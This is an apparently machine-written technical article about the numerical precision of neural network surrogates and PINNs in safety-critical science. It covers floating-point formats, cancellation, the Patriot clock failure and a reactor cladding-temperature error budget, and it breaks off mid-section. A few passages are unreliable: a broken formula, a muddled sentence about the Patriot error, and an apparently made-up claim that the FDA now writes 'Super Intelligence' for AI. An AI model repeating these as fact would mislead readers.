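# Can neural networks reach the numerical precision that safety-critical science needs?

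## Floating-point numbers, errors and the networks that compute physics

Scientific computing is the use of computers to solve the equations that describe physical systems, such as air flowing over a wing or heat spreading through a reactor wall. Engineers have mostly used classical solvers, which are standard numerical methods, such as finite elements or finite differences, that divide space and time into small pieces and solve an approximate equation on them. Over the past decade, researchers have also used neural networks, mostly for their speed. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step to minimize a measure of error called the loss. But when a safety decision depends on the answer, such as whether a vessel will hold its pressure, the user also has to know how many digits of the answer are correct. That depends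 partly on the network and partly on how the computer stores numbers.

### How a computer stores a number

A computer has a fixed number of bits for each number, so it can store most numbers only approximately. The usual scheme, floating point, works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent (how large the number is), and the remaining bits give the significand (its digits):

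$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent}-\text{offset}} \times 1.\text{significand}$$

The offset is a constant that allows for negative exponents. Double precision, or FP64, uses 64 bits, with 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand, whose leading 1 is not stored because it is always there (Carson, *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, 2026). Even a simple decimal such as 0.1 needs rounding, because its base-2 expansion repeats forever (Goldberg, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, 1991). The rounding of 0.1 contributed to the failure of a Patriot missile battery in 1991.

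Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that a format can hold. Rounding to the nearest stored number causes a relative error of at most half that gap, called the unit roundoff, $u$. Some authors, including Goldberg, call the half-gap "machine epsilon", so a factor of two between two sources usually comes from their definitions. With this rounding, every addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two stored numbers returns the exact result times $(1+\delta)$, with $|\delta| \le u$, as long as the result stays within the format's range.

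Four formats matter for neural networks. The bit counts and largest values below come from *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic* (2024), and the epsilons are twice its unit roundoffs. The last column shows the gap between neighbouring stored numbers near 101,325, atmospheric pressure in pascals.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits (with the leading 1) | Machine epsilon | Decimal digits | Largest number | Gap near 101,325 |
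|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 7.8e-3 | 2 to 3 | 3.4e38 | 512 |
| FP16 (half) | 5 | 11 | 9.8e-4 | about 3 | 6.6e4 | too large to store |
| FP32 (single) | 8 | 24 | 1.2e-7 | about 7 | 3.4e38 | 0.0078 |
| FP64 (double) | 11 | 53 | 2.2e-16 | about 16 | 1.8e308 | 1.5e-11 |

FP16 cannot represent atmospheric pressure in pascals, and BF16 stores it as 101,376. Rescaling the data, for example to units of one atmosphere, fixes the range problem but does not increase precision.

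FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers can leave far fewer of them correct. For example, if the pressure is 101,325.12 Pa at one point and 101,325.08 Pa at another, the flow between them depends on the difference, 0.04 Pa. FP32 stores the two values as 101,325.1171875 and 101,325.078125, each accurate to better than three parts in a hundred million. Their difference is 0.0390625, which is wrong by 2.3%. The subtraction itself is exact, but it cancels the leading digits the two values share, so the rounding errors already in the stored values become much larger relative to the result.

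Goldberg calls this catastrophic cancellation and gives a worse example from the quadratic formula, using three-digit arithmetic. When $b = 3.34$, $a = 1.22$ and $c = 2.28$, the exact value of $b^2 - 4ac$ is 0.0292, but $b^2$ rounds to 11.2 and $4ac$ to 11.1, so the computer returns 0.1, more than three times the exact value. Algebra sometimes removes the problem. For example, $(x-y)(x+y)$ is usually safer than $x^2-y^2$ because it subtracts $x$ and $y$ directly rather than their rounded squares.

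No rewriting helps when the problem itself is sensitive. A condition number, as Higham (2020), in *What Is a Condition Number?*, defines it, measures how strongly small changes in the input data affect the solution. For a smooth function of one variable it is

$$\kappa_f(x) = \left|\frac{x f'(x)}{f(x)}\right|,$$

the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. A problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned. The textbook chapter *Problems and conditioning* gives the working rule: a condition number of $10^d$ can cost up to $d$ decimal digits. For the pressure difference the formula gives 101,325.12 / 0.04, or about 2.5 million, so six of single precision's seven digits are at risk, which is roughly what happened.

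The condition number depends on the problem and its data, not on the computer or algorithm. It is useful for judging networks because it measures how much any input error can grow, whatever its source. If a network's output has a relative error of 1e-4 and the next calculation has a condition number of 1,000, the final answer can be off by 10%, even if all the arithmetic is in double precision.

### Three kinds of error

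Rounding is one of three sources of error in a computed number. Modelling error occurs when the equation does not describe the world correctly. For example, an equation for an elastic metal bar fails once the metal yields. Approximation error is the difference between the computed solution and the equation's exact solution, and it arises because the solver's grid is too coarse or the network has not learned enough. Rounding error comes from the arithmetic. Carson further divides approximation error into the error from the grid and the error from stopping an iterative algorithm early, but the three categories are enough to sort most disputes about networks.

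Engineers call the corresponding checks validation and verification. The NPARC Alliance, a NASA and US Air Force partnership on flow-simulation software, describes validation in its *Validation Assessment* as "solving the right equations", which requires experimental data. Verification means solving the equations correctly. The Alliance's *Verification Assessment* recommends comparison with highly accurate solutions and advises against using experiments, because errors of different kinds can cancel and make a bad code look good. A network can likewise have a small approximation error relative to the simulation it learned from and still be inaccurate, because it inherits any errors in that simulation.

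People have often ignored rounding error, which was mostly harmless when everything ran in double precision, but Carson argues that ignoring it is no longer safe. Many standard guarantees for matrix calculations hold only when $nu < 1$, where $n is the size of the problem and $u$ is the unit roundoff. In half precision, $u$ is around 1e-4, so these guarantees stop holding at around $n = 10{,}000$, which is small for a large simulation. However, they are worst-case guarantees, and probabilistic analysis can often replace $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$.

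For approximation error, classical solvers have a well-understood control: the grid spacing $h$. A method has order of convergence $p$ if, for small enough $h$,

$$|\tilde{u}_h - u| \le C h^p,$$

where $u$ is now the exact solution, $\tilde{u}_h$ the computed one and $C$ a constant that does not depend on $h$; the notation is that of *Verifying Numerical Convergence Rates*. Halving the spacing cuts the error about fourfold for a second-order method and sixteenfold for a fourth-order one, until rounding error takes over.

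The order also lets an engineer estimate the error without knowing the true answer. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* gives the example of a simulation that computes the fraction of the incoming air's pressure a supersonic engine inlet preserves. Three grids, each twice as fine as the last, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The second change is about 3.4 times smaller than the first, which corresponds to an observed order of 1.79, compared with a theoretical 2. Extrapolating to zero grid spacing gives 0.9713, with an error band of about 0.1%. According to the same page, settling towards a limit does not prove that the limit is the true physical solution.

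Networks offer no equally dependable way to control error. In *Precision Machine Learning*, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) fitted known formulas with networks of increasing size. They found that the error of smooth networks did not fall along a clean power law, whereas the error of simple interpolation closely followed its theoretical rate. So if the answer changes little when a network is doubled in size, that is weaker evidence of accuracy than if it changes little when a grid is refined.

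### Average error and worst error

Papers on scientific networks mostly report the relative L2 error: the root-mean-square error divided by the root-mean-square size of the true answer. With predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and true values $y_i$,

$$\text{relative L2 error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

The maximum error is the largest error at any point of the domain, and it can be much larger than the relative L2 error. For example, a network might predict the temperature at 10,000 points on a turbine blade where the true temperature is 1,000 K throughout. If it is off by 0.1 K at 9,999 of the points and 50 K too low at the remaining one, the relative L2 error is only 0.05%, but the maximum error is 50 K, or 5%. If the blade is going to crack at that point, a low average error doesn't help predict it.

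The relative L2 error divides the size of the error by the size of the whole solution, so it can be low even when the network is completely wrong in a region where the true values are small. The maximum error over the test points is only a lower bound on the maximum over the domain, since the worst point may lie between them.

### The networks and what they compute

A surrogate is a network trained on existing outputs to predict further ones with less effort than repeating the simulation or experiment that produced them. It might take the dimensions of a bracket and return its peak stress. The training data limit how accurate the surrogate can be, and it does not directly use the equation behind them.

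A physics-informed neural network (PINN) needs no solved examples. The network itself is the solution: it takes a position and returns, say, the displacement there, and training pushes it to satisfy the equation. *Deep Learning in Deterministic Computational Mechanics* (2023) uses an elastic bar as its example. For a bar of length $L$ with constant stiffness $EA$, load $p(x)$ and both ends fixed, the displacement $u$ satisfies $EA\,u'' + p = 0$. A PINN $u_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ then minimises

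$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(EA\,u_\theta''(x_i) + p(x_i)\bigr)^2 + u_\theta(0)^2 + u_\theta(L)^2.$$

The $x_i$ are the collocation points, and the quantity in the large brackets is the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation at each point. The last two terms enforce the boundary conditions at the two ends. For an equation that evolves in time, the loss also has a term for the starting state, as in *Random Neural Network Expressivity for Non-Linear Partial Differential Equations* (2026).

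The residual differs from the error in the solution. If the network's solution is exact at both ends of the bar and the residual has the same value $r$ everywhere, the bar equation gives an error that is largest at the middle, where it equals $rL^2/(8EA)$. A bar ten times as long can therefore have the same training loss and an error a hundred times as large.

A PINN solves one case and usually needs retraining for a new load. A neural operator learns the map from a whole input function, such as a load or an initial state, to the solution. In *Neural Operator* (2021), Kovachki, Li and their colleagues proposed the general form and designed it to use the same parameters on grids of different resolution. After training on a family of cases, a neural operator can handle a new one without further optimisation, unlike a PINN (*OpenPINN/PINO*, 2026). Training usually relies on pairs of inputs and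 solutions from a classical solver, sometimes with a residual term added, so most neural operators are also surrogates. *NOWS* (2025) gives the relative L2 error as a typical loss, which means that training reduces the average error without directly limiting the error at the worst point.

A learned time-stepper takes the state of a system at one moment and returns the state a short time later. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a rollout. At six hours a step, a ten-day weather forecast takes 40 passes through the network, and every pass after the first starts from a state that already contains errors.

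A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and the forces follow from the slope of that energy. Researchers train it on quantum-mechanical calculations that are too slow to repeat at every step when simulating how atoms move. Each step typically covers about a femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes around a million steps. Cancellation matters here too, because the energy barrier to a chemical reaction is a small difference between two large totals.

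Language models are used in scientific work in two ways that need different checks. A model can write a number directly as text, in which case the number of digits doesn't show how many are correct. It can also write a solver program, which an ordinary processor runs, often in FP64. Rounding in that program is as good as in any other, so the danger is a wrong equation, boundary condition or unit.

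### Why machine learning never needed many digits

Most machine learning has gained almost nothing from precision beyond two or three digits. Michaud and colleagues say this is because the training loss is only a proxy for what people care about, such as whether a photograph is labelled correctly, and because many tasks contain uncertainty that no model can remove. For example, several words could reasonably come next in a sentence. Low precision also saves memory and time. Carson lists NVIDIA's H100 processor at 67 trillion operations a second in FP64 and 1,979 trillion in FP16 or BF16, about thirty times as many.

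Scientific users inherit hardware and habits from the rest of deep learning. Petersen (2026), in *Finite-precision arithmetic in deep learning for scientific computing*, notes that engineers increasingly apply these models where high accuracy is essential, and that rounding errors could build up across a network's many layers. Not every scientific use needs more digits. If the equation is only accurate to 1%, reducing the network's error to 1e-8 doesn't help for most purposes. More digits are needed when a later step subtracts nearly equal results, when a simulation runs the network many thousands of times, or when the task is to identify an exact formula from data, where Michaud and colleagues point out that small changes in loss matter a great deal.

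Researchers disagree about how much a wider number format helps PINNs, which sometimes stall in training and settle on a wrong solution. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributed these failures to single precision and reported that plain PINNs solved all the known failure cases in double precision. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) argued in response that higher precision improves accuracy but is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the failures. The controlled tests in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (2026) better support the second view. FP64 lowered the error in every comparison, but on a hard convection problem, switching to FP64 alone turned failure into success in only one of five cases.

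So extra digits lower the smallest error a network can reach, but training still has to reach it. When it does, single precision (FP32) may be enough. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a PINN in FP32 reached a relative L2 error of 4.75e-7 on Burgers' equation, a standard test problem from fluid flow. That error is about four times FP32's machine epsilon.

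## Working out how many correct digits a use needs

Whether an error of 4.75e-7 is small enough depends on the decision the answer will inform. To find out, an engineer can work backwards from that decision to the error allowed in each part of the calculation. This method is much older than neural networks, but it matters more with them because nobody can estimate a network's accuracy from a grid spacing.

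### From the decision to the digits

Engineers start with one quantity in physical units, such as the peak stress in a vessel wall, and a limit it must not cross. The gap between the predicted value and the limit is the margin. Uncertain inputs and an imperfect physical model use up part of the margin, and engineers normally hold some back for things they have not thought of. The part they leave for numerical error is the tolerance, $T$.

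The quantity $Q$ usually depends on several intermediate results $x_i$, some of which may come from a network. If each has an error of at most $e_i$, and the errors are small, the requirement is

$$\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}\right| e_i \le T.$$

Each derivative is a sensitivity, the change in $Q$ for a unit change in $x_i$. For example, if the stress rises by 2 megapascals per degree and temperature errors may change it by at most 6 megapascals, the temperature must be correct to within 3 degrees. If $e_i$ is the largest error allowed in $x_i$, then $x_i$ must have $\log_{10}(|x_i|/e_i)$ correct digits, so an allowed error of 1% requires two digits.

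When errors are random and independent, analysts often add their squares and take the square root, which gives a smaller total than adding their sizes. This is risky for a trained network because it makes the same error every time it receives the same input and often errs in the same direction for similar inputs, so adding the sizes is safer.

When a use subtracts one number from another, the tolerance on the difference determines how many correct digits each number needs. The two pressures from the previous section, 101,325.12 and 101,325.08 Pa, differ by 0.04 Pa. If that difference must be right to within 10%, each pressure may be off by 0.002 Pa, which requires 7.7 digits. Adjacent single-precision numbers near these values are 0.0078 Pa apart, so a network that outputs the two pressures in that format cannot meet the requirement, regardless of training. A network that outputs the difference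 directly needs only one correct digit.

A calculation that takes $n$ steps must also divide the tolerance $T$ among them. If every step adds an error of the same sign, each may contribute only $T/n$. If the signs are random, the limit per step is closer to $T/\sqrt{n}$. In an unstable system the limit is lower than either, because the system amplifies early errors.

### The Patriot failure of 1991

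On 25 February 1991 a US Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

After the radar spotted a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and searched only the range gate, a window around that position. The prediction used the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The system's clock counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted this count to seconds in registers only 24 bits long.

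The problem was the stored value of 0.1. As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out, cutting its base-2 expansion off after 23 digits leaves $0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20})$, or about 0.0999999046. The loss per tick is less than a ten-millionth of a second. But 100 hours contain 3.6 million ticks, and

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} = 0.3433 \text{ seconds}.$$

The timing errors and range-gate shifts below are GAO's.

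| Hours since start-up | Clock ticks | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. So the tolerance was about 137 metres, or a clock error of 0.0687 seconds at the 2,000 metres per second implied by the table. After 100 hours, when the clock reads 360,000 seconds, that is a relative error of 1.9e-7, which requires 6.7 correct digits. The stored value of 0.1 had 6.0. Its error was five times too large for the 100 hours the battery had been running, which was five times the safe limit.

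Rounding 0.1 to the nearest 23-digit value, instead of cutting off the extra digits, would have made the error four times smaller and moved the failure point from 20 hours to 80, which was still too early.

The Army had the information to work out the time limit. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users reported a 20% shift after eight hours, and because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% at 20 hours. According to GAO, officials corrected the software but did not use the data to find out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

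Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone does not explain the failure. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is their difference, which is harmless. But programmers had earlier added a more accurate conversion routine to cope with fast missiles, and they did not call it in all of the half-dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. The conversion produced a 48-bit number, but the extra bits could not restore digits already missing from the stored value of one tenth. Skeel adds that people had other serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

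The same problem arises when a network replaces part of a calculation. If a network overestimates the drag of two similar wings by the same amount, the difference between its two answers can still be accurate. But if an engineer takes one wing's drag from the network and the other's from a classical solver, the errors no longer cancel, even though the solver is more accurate.

### Tolerances in different fields

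Only one of the tolerances in the next table, the cladding limit, is a legal requirement. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires that the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around nuclear fuel, stay at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) in a loss-of-coolant accident. The other tolerances are conventions or physical thresholds, combined with typical values.

- Reactivity depends on the multiplication factor $k$, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to the last. A steady reactor has $k = 1$. With uranium-235 fuel, power can rise uncontrollably fast if $k$ exceeds 1 by about 0.0065. The table allows an error of a tenth of that.
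- Aircraft designers measure drag in counts of 0.0001, and an airliner's drag coefficient is around 0.025. The table assumes that the forces on forward-facing and rear-facing surfaces are each ten times the net drag.
- The International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements recommended in 1976 that radiotherapy deliver the dose to a tumour to within 5%.
- Chemists call an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole "chemical accuracy". The table takes an energy barrier of 20 and a molecule with the total energy of benzene, about 146,000.
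- NASA and many other satellite operators consider an avoidance manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If two satellites should miss each other by 1,000 metres, with an uncertainty of 500 metres, a calculation error of 50 metres changes that probability by about 20%.

The digits are $\log_{10}$ of the number's size divided by the tolerance. When two subtracted numbers share the tolerance equally, each needs another 0.3.

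| Use | Final number | Tolerance | Digits in the final number | Largest number inside the calculation | Digits needed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 1,100 °C | 10 °C, a tenth of a 100 °C margin | 2.0 | 1,100 °C | 2.0 |
| Reactor reactivity | 0.0065 | 0.00065 | 1.0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Aircraft drag coefficient | 0.025 | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Radiotherapy dose | the prescribed dose | 5% of it | 1.3 | the same, since doses only add | 1.3 |
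| Reaction energy barrier (kcal/mol) | 20 | 1 | 1.3 | 146,000 | 5.2 |
| Satellite miss distance | 1,000 m | 50 m | 1.3 | 7,000 km from Earth's centre | 5.1 |

None of the final numbers needs more than three digits. The requirements for more digits come from subtraction, and reformulating the problem can often reduce them. Researchers who train interatomic potentials usually subtract the energies of the isolated atoms first. For benzene this leaves a binding energy of roughly 1,400 kilocalories per mole, so the network needs about three digits instead of five.

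A conventional tolerance can also be too loose for a particular decision. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, the tolerance known as chemical accuracy, changes the rate by a factor of about 5.4. If judging whether a chemical store could overheat requires knowing the rate to within 20%, the barrier must be accurate to about 0.1 kilocalories per mole, a tolerance ten times tighter.

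The table leaves out time, which can need more digits than any other quantity. Many computers count seconds from the start of 1970, and the count is now about 1.8 billion. At that size, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 128 seconds apart. A satellite in low orbit travels nearly 1,000 kilometres in that time, so if a data pipeline converts these timestamps to single precision before training, they become too coarse for calculating the satellite's position.

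### A surrogate for peak cladding temperature

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the fuel heats up before emergency cooling takes effect. Analysts simulate this with a detailed computer code, but they don't know all its inputs exactly, such as how well heat crosses the gap between fuel and cladding. Since 1988, US rules have allowed them to use a realistic calculation that explicitly accounts for the uncertainty instead of a deliberately pessimistic one. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives the usual statistical form of the criterion, which requires the peak temperature to stay below 1,200 °C with at least 95% probability, at a stated confidence level. When the confidence level is also 95%, engineers call the result a 95/95 bound.

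The standard method needs only 59 runs. The analyst draws all the uncertain inputs at random for each run and takes the highest peak temperature as the bound. Let $q$ be the unknown temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of falling below $q$, so all 59 do so with probability $0.95^{59} = 0.048$. The probability that at least one reaches $q$ or more, which makes the highest result a valid bound, is

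$$1 - 0.95^{59} = 0.952.$$

With 58 runs the probability would be 0.949, just too low. The argument does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the distribution, which is much of its appeal. But it covers only one output, and the NRC also limits cladding oxidation and hydrogen production. Bounding all three outputs together by the same method takes 124 runs.

With so few runs, the bound is usually too high. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested the method on a normal distribution, where the true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, they got a bound of 2.313, which is 40.6% too high.

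Suppose, for illustration, that a plant's peak temperature has a mean of 980 °C and a standard deviation of 70 °C. With more runs, the analyst no longer has to use the highest result as the bound. Out of 600 runs, about 30 should exceed the true 95th percentile, and with 95% confidence at least 21 do, so the 21st highest result is a valid upper bound on that percentile.

| Runs | Result used as the bound | Typical bound |
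|---|---|---|
| 59 | highest | 1,142 °C |
| 600 | 21st highest | 1,107 °C |
| 10,000 | 464th highest | 1,098 °C |
| no limit | true 95th percentile | 1,095 °C |

The 59-run method loses 47 °C of margin on average, and its bound varies by about 30 °C from one set of runs to the next. A plant that comfortably meets the criterion can therefore look marginal because of an unlucky set of runs. Recovering most of the lost margin takes hundreds or thousands of runs, which are slow with the detailed code but take very little time with a network.

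But the surrogate's own error has to come out of the margin. Let $Y$ be the detailed code's peak temperature and $\hat{Y}$ the surrogate's. For any temperature $t$ and any allowance $e$,

$$P(Y > t + e) \le P(\hat{Y} > t) + P(Y - \hat{Y} > e).$$

The detailed code can exceed $t + e$ only if the surrogate exceeds $t$ or underestimates by more than $e$. To keep the total chance of this at 5%, the analyst can allow 4% for the surrogate exceeding $t$ and 1% for it underestimating by more than $e$. The analyst must also divide the 5% of doubt about the statistics, here into 1% for the surrogate's output and 4% for its error.

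With 100,000 surrogate runs, the analyst can bound the 96th percentile of the surrogate's output with 99% confidence, at about 1,104 °C. Bounding its error is harder and requires runs of the detailed code that the developers did not use in training. Since $0.99^{321}$ is just under 0.04, the largest underestimate in 321 such runs bounds 99% of all underestimates with 96% confidence. If that largest underestimate is 15 °C, the final bound is 1,104 + 15 = 1,119 °C.

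That is 23 °C better than the typical 59-run result, but the comparison leaves out the other runs the surrogate needed. If the developers trained it on 279 runs, they used 600 in all, and those 600 runs would have given a bound of 1,107 °C without a network. For a single question about a single plant, the surrogate's bound is therefore 12 °C worse than the one from using all 600 runs directly.

A surrogate is worth building when people reuse it. If its inputs include the reactor's power and the size of the break, analysts can use the same network for dozens of operating conditions, each of which would otherwise need its own set of detailed runs. The test runs must also cover those conditions, because the guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the analyst drew the test runs. If the developers retrain the network after seeing a bad test result, they need a new set of test runs.

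The full budget for this example looks as follows.

| Item | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Legal limit | 1,204 °C |
| Bound from the surrogate's output | 1,104 °C |
| Margin before numerical errors | 100 °C |
| Charge for the surrogate's error | 15 °C |
| Left for the detailed code's own errors and a reserve | 85 °C |

An error of 15 °C in 1,104 °C corresponds to 1.9 correct digits. Single precision is far more than enough for the output, since the gap between adjacent values at this size is 0.0001 °C. In BF16 the gap is 8 °C, so rounding the output could alone cause an error of 4 °C, out of the 15 °C allowed.

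An average error would have been a misleading measure of this surrogate. If its errors follow a normal distribution, a largest underestimate of 15 °C in 321 runs corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 5 °C, or 0.5% of the temperature. The 70 °C spread in temperatures is a better basis for judging that error than the temperature itself, because a network that ignored its inputs and always returned 980 °C would have a relative L2 error of only 7%.

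The errors may also be largest near the limit, where they matter most. Hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam and releases heat, and the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises, so the peak temperature can climb steeply there. A smooth network trained mostly on milder cases may miss this steep rise. Only about 16 of the 321 test runs would fall in the hottest 5%, so extra tests there would be worthwhile.

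### When extra digits are wasted

Many engineers would say that precision beyond the uncertainty of the inputs is pointless, and for a single prediction they are mostly right. If uncertainty in the inputs causes a spread of 70 °C and the network adds an independent random error of 7 °C, the combined spread is $\sqrt{70^2 + 7^2} = 70.3$ °C. Reducing the network's error from 7 °C to a millionth of a degree would narrow the spread by half a percent. A reasonable rule is to aim for a numerical error about a tenth as large as the effect of the input uncertainty, and to spend further effort on measuring the inputs better.

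The argument fails when the use depends on the difference between two predictions. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a new fuel runs 5 °C hotter than the old one. The uncertain inputs shift both temperatures in much the same way, so the difference can be known to a degree or two even though each temperature is uncertain by 70 °C. The network's errors for the two fuels may not cancel, however, and errors of 15 °C could reverse the answer. The numerical tolerance therefore has to be based on the 5 °C difference.

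Derivatives are differences over a short distance, so they are worse. If each value of a function $f$ has an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the slope estimated from two points a distance $h$ apart has an error of up to

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{h} + \frac{h}{2}\,|f''|.$$

A small $h$ magnifies the errors in the values, and a large $h$ adds error from the curvature of $f$. The best choice of $h$ gives an error of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon |f''|}$, so when $f$ and its derivatives are all of order 1, values good to six digits give a slope good to fewer than three. Software can differentiate a network exactly, without choosing $h$, but the result is the slope of the network, not of the true function. A ripple of 1 °C in the predicted temperature that repeats with every 1% change in reactor power hardly affects the prediction, yet it adds errors of up to 6 °C per 1% of power to the slope. Anyone who uses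 a network to find sensitivities or optimize a design therefore has to test its slopes separately.

Long runs can turn a harmless error into a serious one, as happened with the Patriot's clock. Computer-assisted proofs are another exception, because a theorem about an equation has no uncertain inputs whose uncertainty could outweigh the numerical error. When a computation disagrees with an experiment, the numerical error has to be well below the disagreement for anyone to tell whether the physical model or the arithmetic is at fault.

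### What standards and regulators require

The main engineering standards and regulators mostly require the developer to choose an accuracy criterion for the intended use, justify it and show that the model meets it. None sets a general rule for the number of correct digits.

NASA-STD-7009B, NASA's standard for models and simulations (NASA, 2024), requires a project to record its acceptance criteria for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity. The criteria for verification and validation include accuracy and precision, and the standard counts floating-point rounding among the numerical errors to assess. It rates the quality of verification from 0 to 4. At level 2 most of the important errors satisfy the project's requirements, at level 3 all the important ones do, and at level 4 all errors do. Because the project sets these requirements, a team that chooses a loose tolerance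 can reach level 4 with an inaccurate model. NASA partly guards against this by making its delegated technical authority responsible for ensuring that the criteria are appropriate.

On the validation scale, a developer may validate a surrogate against a more detailed simulation instead of measurements, but the surrogate can reach level 4 this way only if the detailed simulation itself meets the conditions for level 4. In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) applies the same credibility evaluation to machine-learning surrogates as to other models when they support critical decisions. NASA notes that a surrogate takes on all the limitations of the simulation behind it and adds its own. In the cladding example, the 15 °C allowance covers the network's departure from the code but not the code's departure from a real reactor. NASA also recommends evidence that the training data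 include abnormal conditions and that the validation data are independent of the training data. The handbook is guidance, and the standard itself binds a NASA project only when a directive cites it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the most widely used engineering standards on the subject. Its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists standards for solid mechanics (V&V 10), fluid flow and heat transfer (V&V 20) and medical devices (V&V 40). For machine learning it lists a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, but no published standard. Kaizer's presentation *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* describes a possible framework. It is not a standard, but its ideas may well influence both ASME and the NRC, because Kaizer chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI and machine learning and reviews reactor safety models at the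 NRC. The shared vocabulary in ASME's *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022) also predates most of this work, and a new edition is due in 2027.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats simulations and machine learning separately. Its final guidance for physics-based models, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), draws on ASME's V&V 40 and ties the evidence a manufacturer should provide to the risk of the decision. The guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. It is unclear whether it covers PINNs, which are neural networks but solve a physical equation, so a manufacturer who wants to use one would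 be wise to ask the agency first.

For drugs, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce evidence about safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page that lists publications up to January 2026, still describes it as a draft. FDA and its European counterpart have also agreed on ten guiding principles, published that month. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", which matters when searching for newer documents.

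The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects applicants to choose their own performance measures and to quantify how well a model generalizes to new data.

The NRC's cladding rule comes closest to a numerical requirement because it sets a limit of 1,204 °C, but the analyst still has to work out how much of the margin below that limit numerical error may use up. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that good modelling practice has lagged behind the use of machine learning in science. Until a standard for machine learning appears, a developer can apply the existing standards and add the tests a network needs, such as measuring its worst-case error on new runs and checking its slopes separately.

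## Finding where a network's error comes from

A network that misses its tolerance may be too small to represent the answer, may have had too little data, may have stopped training too soon, or may be limited by rounding error. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the wrong one can waste a lot of computing time. For example, running a reactor code another 300 times to get more data won't help if the network hasn't yet fitted the runs it already has.

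### Splitting the error into parts

Michaud and colleagues compare three networks of the same shape. Let $E_D$ be a network's error on the training data $D$, and $E$ its error over all the inputs it might receive. Then $f_{\text{best}}$ is the network with the lowest possible $E$, $f_{\text{fit}}$ is the one with the lowest possible $E_D$, and $f_{\text{used}}$ is the one that training actually found. The training error splits into four parts:

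$$
E_D(f_{\text{used}}) = \underbrace{E_D(f_{\text{used}}) - E_D(f_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{E_D(f_{\text{fit}}) - E(f_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{sampling luck}} + \underbrace{E(f_{\text{fit}}) - E(f_{\text{best}})}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{E(f_{\text{best}})}_{\text{architecture error}}
$$

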